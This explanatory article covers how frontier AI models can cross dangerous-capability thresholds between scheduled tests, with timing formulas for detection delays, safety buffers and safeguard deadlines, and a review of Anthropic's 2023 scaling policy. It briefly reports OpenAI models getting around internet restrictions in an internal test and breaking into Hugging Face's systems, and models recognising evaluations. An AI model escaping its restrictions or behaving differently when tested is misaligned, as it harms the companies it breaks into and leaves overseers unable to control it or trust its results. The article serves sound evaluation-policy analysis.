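# Responding when an AI model may have crossed a capability threshold between scheduled evaluations

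## How a model can cross a capability threshold between tests

Companies that build the most advanced AI models periodically test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a set level of ability. But the models change between tests. Suppose a company tests a model in January and finds that it is below that level. In February, its engineers train the model further and give it a web browser and a tool for running code. The next test is due in April. If the February changes bring the model up to the set level, the company will run it for several weeks without knowing that its own rules require stronger safeguards.

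A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which a developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Most developers define their thresholds in words rather than as test scores. For instance, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the ability to give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Someone has to judge from test results whether a model fits that description, so people can disagree about whether even a well-tested model has crossed the threshold.

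A developer sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards in a frontier safety framework. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. Their thresholds most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve companies commit to when or how often they will test, and seven commit to drawing out the model's full ability when they do. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most of these arrangements are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

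Most promises in these frameworks are if-then commitments: if a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies a named safeguard or stops until it can. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to pausing further development of a model when the company cannot reach the security level the model requires. Crossings between tests are difficult to handle because these commitments depend on what the model can do, while the company can act only on what its staff have found out.

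Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. The same model can score very differently depending on how much elicitation the testers do. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so doubling the computation and using a method twice as efficient both count as a doubling. Some developers have used it as a rough gauge of how much a model has improved since its last test. It works less well for improvements made after the main training run. A now superseded version of Anthropic's policy measured those in calendar months because Anthropic had no better measure.

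### Routes to a crossing

The simplest way for a model to cross a threshold between tests is through more training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later checkpoint may succeed where an earlier one failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw this in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI tests models on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model attacks from a foothold inside. The first checkpoint it tested completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, but not "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The ranges are small and have no active defenders, and no developer defines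 a capability threshold by either one. Still, a company that tested only at each new release would have had no test due between those two checkpoints.

A model's ability can also keep rising after training stops, for example when it is given more computation at the time of use. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied that cap on a set of hacking tasks and estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. Without any retraining, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million.

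At the frontier, the same change in budget moved the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because, by AISI's description, the longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. The extra ability is not expensive to reach. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, an average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI also warns that a gain of this sort could take a model over a capability threshold, but its example, in which success rises from 5% to 30%, is hypothetical, not measured.

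It is uncertain how far this carries over to other kinds of danger. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, though the gains differed widely between models. The gain was only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark that testers already run with large budgets. Scores on HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, also barely changed. Because the gains vary this much, a developer cannot correct a capped score by a standard factor. None of the benchmarks measured help with biological weapons, so the size of the effect is unknown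 for one of the most common thresholds. Newer models tended to make better use of large budgets, so a cap that barely lowered an older model's score may lower its successor's considerably.

Tools, prompts and light further training can have a similar effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. If a model trained with computation C performs as well after an improvement as an unimproved model trained with an estimated computation C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

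Toolformer, a small language model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used more than twenty times as much training computation. The fine-tuning added about 0.1% to Toolformer's training computation. A company that retested only after a set increase in raw training computation would have measured almost no increase. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results, had little confidence in any single estimate, and stressed that many of the gains were confined to particular kinds of task. The models they studied are also old now. But the general pattern has lasted. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

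Wider access is a less obvious route, since the model itself may not change. A model with new permissions on a company's network can do things that it could not do in a closed test, and a larger group of users will find prompts and tools that the testers missed. Much of this happens before public release. Developers often deploy a model inside the company first, and they increasingly rely on their most capable models for their own research. Yet *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before public release.

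For some dangers, testing close to release is early enough. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, explains that misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide release. It treats three kinds of ability differently: acting autonomously, deceiving evaluators, and helping a sophisticated adversary who might steal the model. These can cause harm before the model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around their internet restrictions during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

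Finally, the January test may have been wrong. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team then put the same model inside a better scaffold, the software that organises a model's steps and gives it tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a low score may reflect behaviour that occurs only in tests.

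An underestimate of this kind is easy to confuse with a gain from new tools, because in both cases a model that passed later turns out to be more capable than its score indicated, but the remedies differ. If the better scaffold already existed in January and the testers did not try it, the company needed a more thorough test. If someone invented it in February, the January test was as good as it could have been, and only a second test would have helped.

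### Why developers cannot test all the time

A model's capabilities may change in any week, but weekly testing is roughly feasible only for quick automated tests. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can finish an assessment made up mostly of automated benchmarks within days. Such an assessment can show that a new model is no more capable than an older one already judged safe, which is often enough for a model well below the frontier. Near a threshold, developers also need to assess whether the model can remove the specific obstacles that now stop an attacker. This requires outside specialists and manual testing, and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. The most direct evidence comes from simulating an attack, for example by giving novices laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The Forum describes these studies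 as extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run them for every model.

A half-trained model may also do badly on a benchmark before fine-tuning for reasons that have little to do with what it will be able to do a month later. Some developers therefore watch indicators that are easy to measure during training and start a full assessment when one of them jumps. The Forum says that nobody can yet reliably translate a rise on a benchmark into a real-world ability, so a jump is only a reason to investigate further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects to schedules that wait for a jump, because by the time anyone notices it, the jump may already be larger than the planned safeguards can handle. It recommends testing at frequent, fixed intervals instead. Early warning also depends on some milder ability appearing well before the dangerous one,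 and Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee that the two will appear in that order, or far enough apart for a scheduled test to fall between them.

Tests can prove that a model has an ability but, on any schedule, cannot prove that it lacks one. A failure shows only that these testers, with these tools and this budget, did not find the ability. In its own framework, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper limit on ability at all. They allow an exception in principle for misuse, because testers need only be better than attackers at finding what the model can do, and a company can give its testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. The exception no longer holds if someone steals the model, and it does not cover a model that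 acts on its own and uses abilities its testers never found.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with independent evaluators working inside the company. This assessment would mainly cover how the company monitors and restricts its internal models, and whether those models behave as intended. The evaluators would hear in February that the model had new tools, but they would still need days or weeks to find out what it could do with them.

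### Four dates and two deadlines

If we add invented dates to the opening example, the model crosses the threshold on 20 February and the April test begins on the 6th. The company decides on 17 April that the threshold has been reached, and the required safeguards are in effect by 8 May. The detection delay, from the crossing to the start of the test, is 45 days. Testing and deliberation take another 11 days, and putting the safeguards in place takes 21. The exposure period, when the model is above the threshold without the required safeguards, therefore totals 77 days.

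Nobody observes the first of the four dates. After the April result, the company can say that the crossing probably happened after the January test, but it cannot say even that if the January test was poor. The company will have records of the other three dates, so any rule about timing has to be based on those.

A deadline for testing limits the gap between one test and the next. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to assess its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Such a rule does not require the company to have safeguards ready when the result arrives. A deadline for acting limits the mitigation window, which is the time the company allows itself to put safeguards in place. But a company that promises safeguards within 30 days of a positive finding does not have to do anything until someone tests the model. Even a company that keeps both promises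 can run a model for a long time without the safeguards it needs. If the company tests every 90 days and a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, the model runs for 89 days before the next test can start the 30-day window.

It also matters when the second deadline starts to run. If it runs from the start of the test, the time the company spends deliberating counts toward the deadline. If it runs from the company's decision, the company can take another month to decide what to make of an awkward result, and keep the model in use meanwhile, without missing a deadline.

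## Calculating whether a response will come in time

Testing often and installing safeguards quickly both shorten the exposure period. A company can also set its test to raise the alarm at a level of ability below the capability threshold. The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends margins large enough to last from one calibration of the thresholds to the next.

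To compare a buffer with the other durations, the company has to express it as the number of months a model takes to climb from the alarm level to the threshold. Maintenance engineers have long used a similar quantity in the delay-time model, which *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) traces to work by Christer in 1982. In this model, a machine develops a hidden defect and fails some time later, and only an inspection between those two events can prevent the failure. Engineers can estimate the delay from a record of past repairs and breakdowns. An AI developer has few earlier crossings to learn from, so its figure for the buffer is closer to a guess.

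### From four durations to a probability

Call the detection delay D, the time to test and decide A, the time to install safeguards M, and the buffer B. D now runs from the date when the model reaches the alarm level, since that is the level the test should catch. The safeguards take effect D + A + M after that date, and the model reaches the threshold B after it. So:

exposure = max(0, D + A + M − B)

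The maximum keeps the exposure at zero when a company finishes early. With no buffer, the dates from the previous section give 45 + 11 + 21 = 77 days. A buffer helps only if a test falls inside it early enough. Suppose the model had been improving gradually and the January test began on the 6th. With a 30-day buffer, the model reaches the alarm level on 21 January, just after that test, and the next test is 75 days away. The exposure is 75 + 11 + 21 − 30, which is still 77 days. With a 60-day buffer, the model reaches the alarm level on 22 December, the January test detects this, and the safeguards are in effect by 7 February, 13 days before the crossing.

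The company cannot know D in advance. If it tests every T months, and the model is equally likely to reach the alarm level at any point between two tests, then D is equally likely to take any value from 0 to T. The response comes in time when D is no greater than B − A − M, the slack that remains in the buffer after testing and installation. The chance of acting in time is therefore:

(B − A − M) / T

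A negative result means a chance of 0, and a result above 1 means a chance of 1.

Suppose a hypothetical company tests every 3 months, needs half a month to test and decide, needs 2 months to install safeguards, and has a 4-month buffer. This leaves 1.5 months of slack, which is half the interval between tests, so the company acts in time in 50% of cases. If it builds the safeguards beforehand and only has to switch them on, installation time falls to 0.25 months. The slack grows to 3.25 months, which is longer than the interval between tests, so the chance of acting in time rises to 100%.

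If progress is twice as fast, the model goes from the alarm level to the threshold in 2 months. The unprepared company needs 2.5 months after the test begins, so it responds too late even if the test begins on the day the model reaches the alarm level. The prepared company has 1.25 months of slack and about a 42% chance of responding in time.

| Pace of progress | Safeguards | A + M (months) | B (months) | Chance of acting in time | Average exposure (months) | Longest exposure (months) |
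|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Built after the alarm | 2.5 | 4 | 50% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Original | Built beforehand | 0.75 | 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | Built after the alarm | 2.5 | 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Doubled | Built beforehand | 0.75 | 2 | 42% | 0.5 | 1.75 |

These columns measure time, but harm may not grow in proportion to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping the source of a problem can prevent further damage without undoing the earlier consequences.

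By the same formula, a company can be sure of acting in time only if it keeps the testing interval T at or below B − A − M. At the original pace, the unprepared company would need a test every 1.5 months. At the doubled pace, no testing schedule would let it act in time. A company might instead accept some chance of being late. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) applies this idea to machines, with engineers choosing the next inspection date so that the probability of a failure before that date stays below a limit Q. The equivalent rule here is T ≤ (B − A − M)/(1 − Q). With Q at 10%, the unprepared company could test about every 1.7 months at the original pace.

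Some schedules time tests by the model's progress instead of the calendar. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and set a sixfold buffer. When progress speeds up under such a rule, the interval between tests shrinks along with the buffer. At the doubled pace, T would fall to 1.5 months, and the prepared company's chance would be 83% instead of 42%. The unprepared company would still have no chance, because its engineers would need just as long to install the safeguards.

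A company that is unsure how fast its models will improve should not just use an average buffer. Suppose B is equally likely to be 2 months or 6. The average is still 4, but the prepared company now acts in time in about 71% of cases, not 100%, because the extra time when B is 6 months cannot make up for late responses when B is 2.

Adding A to M also assumes that installation waits for the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides a response into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and notes that these steps may overlap. For instance, a warning can trigger automated limits before anyone understands the cause. If the unprepared company starts installing safeguards on the day a test begins, the two weeks of testing overlap with the two months of installation. At the original pace, its chance of responding in time rises from 50% to 67%. But it will do some of that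 work for models that turn out not to need it.

A company can also stop the model from improving, as its if-then commitments may require. A speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the practical result of such commitments as a roadmap of which safeguards a company will need and when. If the halt comes before the threshold and freezes the model's ability, M no longer matters and the chance becomes (B − A)/T. Even for the unprepared company, that is 100% at the original pace and 50% at the doubled pace.

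But halting training does not prevent gains from new tools or larger token budgets, so the company would have to freeze those too. The company also cannot recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly includes whether a deployment can be reversed among the factors that should affect when developers test.

### Irregular test dates and missed detections

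So far the tests have come exactly three months apart. If the gaps instead alternate between one month and five, the average gap is still three months, but the average detection delay rises from 1.5 months to 2.17. The five-month gaps take up five-sixths of the time, so a model is five times as likely to reach the alarm level during a long gap as during a short one, and detection then takes another 2.5 months on average.

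This is the waiting-time paradox. *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (2020) explains that passengers wait longer than they would expect from the average gap between buses, unless the buses come at completely regular intervals. The general formula for the mean delay is E[T²]/(2E[T]), where T is the length of a gap and E means the average over all gaps.

*The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) derives the mean wait from a graph of the time remaining until the next bus, or in this case the next test, against the date. The line jumps up after each test and slopes down to zero at the following one, so each gap of length T forms a triangle with area T²/2. The mean wait is the total area divided by the total time. For alternating gaps of one and five months, the areas are 0.5 and 12.5, so the mean wait is 13/6, or about 2.17 months. This derivation assumes that the gaps are independent,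 which alternating gaps are not, but *Optimal time estimation and the clock uncertainty relation for stochastic processes* (2024) states the same formula without that assumption.

The unprepared company has 1.5 months of slack at the original pace. It can respond in time to anything that happens during a one-month gap, but only to what happens in the last 1.5 months of a five-month gap. This covers 2.5 months out of every six, so its chance of responding in time falls from 50% to about 42%. Its exposure more than doubles, with the longest possible exposure rising from 1.5 months to 3.5 and the average from 0.4 months to 1.0. Promising four tests a year therefore gives much less protection than promising never to leave more than three months between tests.

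Tests can also miss a model that is above the alarm level. If each test independently catches such a model with probability p, the mean delay is T(1/p − 1/2). The first test arrives after T/2 on average, and an average of 1/p − 1 tests miss before one succeeds, each adding T to the delay. With three-month intervals and p = 50%, the mean delay is 4.5 months. At the original pace, the prepared company's chance of acting in time falls from 100% to about 52%.

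Even that is optimistic, because repeated misses are rarely independent. If the testers missed an ability because their scaffold was poor, the same scaffold will probably miss it again next quarter, and if the model recognised the test, it may well do so again. Suppose that half of the models that reach the alarm level are easy to catch, with a 90% chance per test, and half are hard to catch, with a 10% chance. The company's first test still catches 50%, but a model it misses is probably one of the hard ones, and the next test has only an 18% chance of catching it. The mean delay is about 15 months, more than three times the 4.5 months that the formula gives for p = 50%.

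Repeating a test is most useful when the testers change something, such as the tools, the budget or the people, which takes time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build scaffolds for the particular model or re-run failed tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

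Twenty business days is about 0.9 months, so the half month assumed above for testing and deciding is short. The longer figure lowers the unprepared company's chance at the original pace from 50% to about 36%. The extra time can still be worth taking. If it raised p from 50% to 80%, the prepared company's chance would rise from 52% to about 75%. A company that cannot install its safeguards quickly has much less time to test thoroughly.

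### A model of detection lags

A single value of p also doesn't reflect how much the AI model's capability has risen. A test that misses a model just above some level may catch it later, when it is well above. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this. It puts all dangers on one scale and assumes that evaluators can rank their tests by the level of danger each can detect. A "test sensitivity" gives the rate at which the tests detect danger at each level. In this model, tests for anything above the AI system's true level always come back negative, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test comes back positive, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

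If the sensitivity is a constant k, the true level is y and the threshold is c, the chance that the evaluators have noticed the crossing is 1 − exp(−k(y − c)). This chance is zero at the threshold and rises as the system moves past it. On these assumptions some lag is unavoidable, though more sensitive tests shorten it.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the lag on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The sensitive tests notice the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the weaker ones after 1.5. The weaker tests miss it altogether in just under 10% of cases. (Values of 2 and 0.5 for k reproduce these figures.)

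The paper then assumes that the evaluators had no resources to build good tests for dangers above level 6. The chance of a complete miss is then about 10% with the sensitive tests and 40% with the weaker ones. The average lag of the weaker tests falls to 1.27 steps because many of the slow detections have become complete misses, which the average leaves out. If the threshold lies in the region where testing is poor, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

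Putting all the effort into tests for more severe dangers does not work well either. If the only good tests are above level 6, evaluators usually notice the crossing, but about one step later, and they badly underestimate the system until then. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate a market in which competition erodes spending on new tests. The estimates are accurate while the early tests are still relevant, then fall far behind just past the threshold. If a government sees that risks are repeatedly underestimated and more capable systems are about to appear, they suggest that it require developers to scale up in smaller steps.

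These numbers illustrate a mechanism, and nobody has fitted them to real tests. The authors looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, but could not readily infer a test's sensitivity from the results. The paper's model leaves out the false alarms that real tests produce. It measures time in steps of AI progress and includes no calendar interval between tests, no buffer and no time for installing safeguards.

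A crude buffer is easy to add. If the alarm is two units below the threshold and the response takes one step, the evaluators have to notice within one unit of the alarm level. They do so 86% of the time with the sensitive tests and 39% of the time with the weaker ones.

The later paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does include the time needed to respond, but it models a treaty. Two countries agree to pause frontier AI development, and the one that is behind secretly resumes. Unless the pause ends first, the leader stays ahead only if the time to detect the breach plus the time to restart its own programme is shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up. This catch-up time plays the same role as B.

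In Gan's example, catch-up time is 12 months when the pause begins, 8.61 months a year later and 5.74 months after two years. It falls even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a secret programme that starts later has more of it to use. A rule that requires detection within 12 months is therefore adequate only at the beginning. If the rival resumes after a year and the leader finds out ten months later, the leader has met the rule's deadline but has already lost its lead.

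Gan also estimates that paying for the monitoring that deters a breach remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months if the leader can restart at once, and for 10.9 months if restarting takes two months. These figures rest on assumed payoffs and an assumed growth rate, and a country catching up with a rival is different from a model approaching a threshold. The shrinking window is still relevant to AI developers, because a buffer that lasts four months this year may last two months next year. A company therefore cannot calculate its response times only once.

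### Crossings that arrive with new versions

The formula for the chance of acting in time assumes that a crossing is equally likely on any date, but many crossings probably come with new versions of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out a crossing. These announcements are weaker evidence that crossings cluster around new versions than they seem, because developers do much of their testing on new models and would find crossings in them even if many had happened at other times.

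Clustering helps a company that tests every new version immediately, because D is then close to zero. Suppose six in ten models reach the alarm level in a new version and the other four reach it at times spread evenly between tests. At the original pace, the unprepared company responds in time to all of the six and half of the four, so its overall chance is 80% instead of 50%.

That figure applies if the new version is near the bottom of the buffer. A large improvement can take a model past both the alarm level and the threshold in one step. B is then effectively zero, so the exposure is A + M no matter how promptly the test begins, which is 2.5 months for the unprepared company and 0.75 months for the prepared one. The company can prevent misuse by keeping the new version from users until the safeguards are ready, but someone could still steal the model before then.

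Safeguards built in advance protect against such a jump, but a buffer does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends both because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. It finds that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them beforehand, which leaves M long when the buffer fails.

### Which event starts the clock

A company cannot start a deadline at the crossing, because the crossing is unobserved, but it can approximate such a deadline by limiting the durations it controls. If T + A + M never exceeds B, and the tests work, there is no exposure after a gradual climb. A deadline that starts at a "determination", the company's formal finding that a model has reached the threshold, leaves one of those durations without a limit.

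Suppose a company has no buffer, tests every three months and promises safeguards within one month of a determination. Testing takes half a month. If the company decides at once, the exposure can last at most 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 months. If it deliberates for six months, the exposure can last 10.5 months. Shortening the window for safeguards does little to help, because even a window of zero leaves 9.5 months. If there is no deadline for the determination, neither A nor the exposure has a limit. For any such rule, including the 30-day update rule in Anthropic's 2026 policy, it is therefore important to know what starts the count and who decides when that has happened.

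A company can deliberate for a long time in good faith because its thresholds are loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. Bova and colleagues also warn of motivated reasoning, in which people under a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives and then work to justify the dismissal. The detection lag may be short in such a case, but the company still treats the system as safer than it is.

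The threshold may also move. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that thresholds will change because society will adapt as AI improves. That is reasonable, but a company that can revise a threshold while deciding whether a model has crossed it has another way to delay the decision.

One remedy is to count the response deadline from an event that outsiders can date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify that a threshold has been crossed, and proposes a procedure for translating each company's wording into numerical floors that an auditor can check. If the deadline were counted from a score above the floor, the company could still dispute what the score meant, but the dispute would not pause the deadline.

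The company could also agree to treat the threshold as crossed by default if it has not reached a decision within one month of the start of a test. Deliberation could then never push A above one month. In the example, the longest possible exposure would be 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 months, or one month if the company also had a four-month buffer and the model improved gradually.

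## Anthropic's 2023 policy and its safety buffer

In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one of the first frontier safety frameworks. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, by analogy with the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and placed Anthropic's own models at level 2 (Anthropic, 2023). A model would reach level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training such a model further, Anthropic would have to protect it against theft by criminals and terrorists. The company could deploy it only if experts had tried hard to misuse it and failed.

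The policy gave one number for the interval between tests and another for the buffer, so readers can check whether the two are consistent.

### A 4x interval inside a 6x buffer

Anthropic wanted to stop training just before a model reached level 3. This is hard to do precisely, because thorough tests take time and a half-trained model may not yet show its full ability. The company therefore designed its tests to give a warning early, aiming for the level a model would reach with one-sixth of the effective compute needed for level 3. It promised to run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to run them every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

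Suppose a model reaches the alarm level with 1 unit of effective compute and the threshold with 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches 1 unit and finds nothing. The next test is due at almost 4 units. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model crosses the threshold. Training can safely continue during the test only if the staff finish within that margin. If the buffer were 4x, the same as the testing interval, there would be no margin, and Anthropic would have to stop training whenever it tested.

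Anthropic promised to pause training if a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, so the 1.5x margin has to cover only the time needed for testing and deciding, not for installing safeguards.

The sixfold figure was a target, however, and Anthropic did not show how it had translated that target into test scores. It planned to estimate effective compute from general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, but a dangerous ability may not rise at the same rate as those measures. For autonomy, the company listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about 2 to 8 hours, including writing a simple worm that spreads a language model to poorly protected computers. A model passed a task by succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks triggered a warning.

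Anthropic called this 50% mark conservative and said it provided the buffer, but gave no measurement linking a 50% score to one-sixth of the compute. Elsewhere in the document, it used the same 50% score to define level 3. Read literally, this definition sets the alarm and the threshold at the same score, which leaves no buffer.

This caused an argument in 2024, after Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus and described the 50% score as a "yellow line". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the LessWrong forum, objected that the score had been the threshold itself, not a warning below it. An Anthropic employee replied that a yellow line is the score above which the company can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, so it should be below the level at which the ability is definitely present.

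Another commenter read the documents and mostly agreed with the employee, concluding that the threshold referred to a broad class of tasks and that the five in the appendix were placeholders. The commenter added that, in that case, either the five tasks made a poor warning test or Anthropic had judged them easy for their class without saying so. The critic accepted the correction. The two sides needed a close reading to establish which score counted as the warning, which suggests that the 6x buffer was more of an intention than a measured distance.

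### What the margin is worth in months

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln k / ln g months to grow by a factor of k. The table shows this time for the interval, the buffer and the margin between them.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 4x (months) | Time to grow 6x (months) | Margin for testing, 1.5x (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8x | 6.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
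| 15x | 6.1 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| 30x | 4.9 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| 35x | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

The rates of 15x and 30x are round numbers for illustration. The other two come from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, which estimates average growth at the frontier from 2018 to early 2024. The computation used in training grew about 4.2x a year, and better algorithms multiplied its effect by a further 2.8x, for a combined 11.8x. Anthropic cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, for both figures. It then multiplies by 3 for improvements made after the main training run, which it calls an informal estimate, bringing the total to about 35x. This factor accounts for the whole difference between the top and bottom rows, but tripling the growth rate shortens the margin by only about 30%.

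A more serious problem is that a yearly average is a poor guide to a single training run. If a hypothetical run uses computation at a constant rate and would cross the threshold on day 90, it reaches 4 of the 6 units on day 60, which leaves 30 days for testing. If it would cross on day 45, only 15 days remain. The European code treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, which would barely fit into 30 days and would not fit into 15. Anthropic could still pause training during the test, but the buffer was supposed to make that unnecessary.

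Anthropic has more time between training runs, because the three-month test comes before the fourfold-compute test. At 15x a year, effective compute roughly doubles in three months, leaving about 4.9 months after the test before the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes this use of the two rules. The company tested new models that had four times the compute of the last one tested, including in the middle of training, and retested its most capable model every three months.

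Neither rule protected against a sudden gain from a new technique. Some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a twentyfold increase in training computation, so a single discovery could use up the buffer between two tests. Anthropic's definition of level 3 allowed for some of this by including any model that could reach the dangerous ability with extra fine-tuning, tools or prompting for less than 1% of its original training cost. But this covered only techniques the company knew about when it ran the test.

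### Six responses to an alarm

If the safeguards for the next level already existed, Anthropic only had to make sure they were active before it continued training. If they did not exist, it would pause training and investigate whether the model was close to the threshold.

The investigation might find that the test had been too cautious, meaning it had triggered more than sixfold below the threshold. Anthropic would then write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. A provision like this is necessary because the first version of any such test may well trigger too early, but it also gives a company that wants to resume training a reason to find fault with the test. One commenter on Anthropic's later announcement of version 2.0 complained that it let the company "retroactively declare red lines green". The main check was that the board had to approve any amendment after consulting the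 Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also received the test results.

If the model turned out to be close to the threshold, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put the required protections against theft in place. The company set no deadline for this. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models in the meantime.

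If the model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights. The lockdown is pre-authorised, since staff would not have to wait for a meeting before restricting access. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would meet at once to decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights. The company would then investigate in detail and change the policy to prevent this from happening again, for instance by testing more often.

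The remaining provision covered a model already in use that turned out to be more capable than its tests had indicated. If better elicitation showed that the model could pass the tests, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If it found an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. Anthropic expected to seldom have to withdraw a model, because one that passed the tests should still be below the threshold.

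This relies on the buffer when it is least dependable. Suppose the original test placed a model slightly below the alarm level but underestimated it by more than sixfold. The model is then already past the threshold, and existing customers are using it. The next scheduled test could be up to three months away, and even if it revealed the problem, Anthropic had set no deadline for checking how customers used the model.

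### Half the time an attacker needs

Anthropic's closest thing to a numerical deadline applied to a different problem, the discovery of a new way around a level 3 model's safeguards. This could be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The company promised to fix such weaknesses promptly, for example within "50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur". By that standard, if an attacker would need 30 days to turn a jailbreak into a catastrophe, Anthropic would have 15 days to fix it. The other 15 days are a margin in case the fix takes longer than planned or the attacker works faster than expected.

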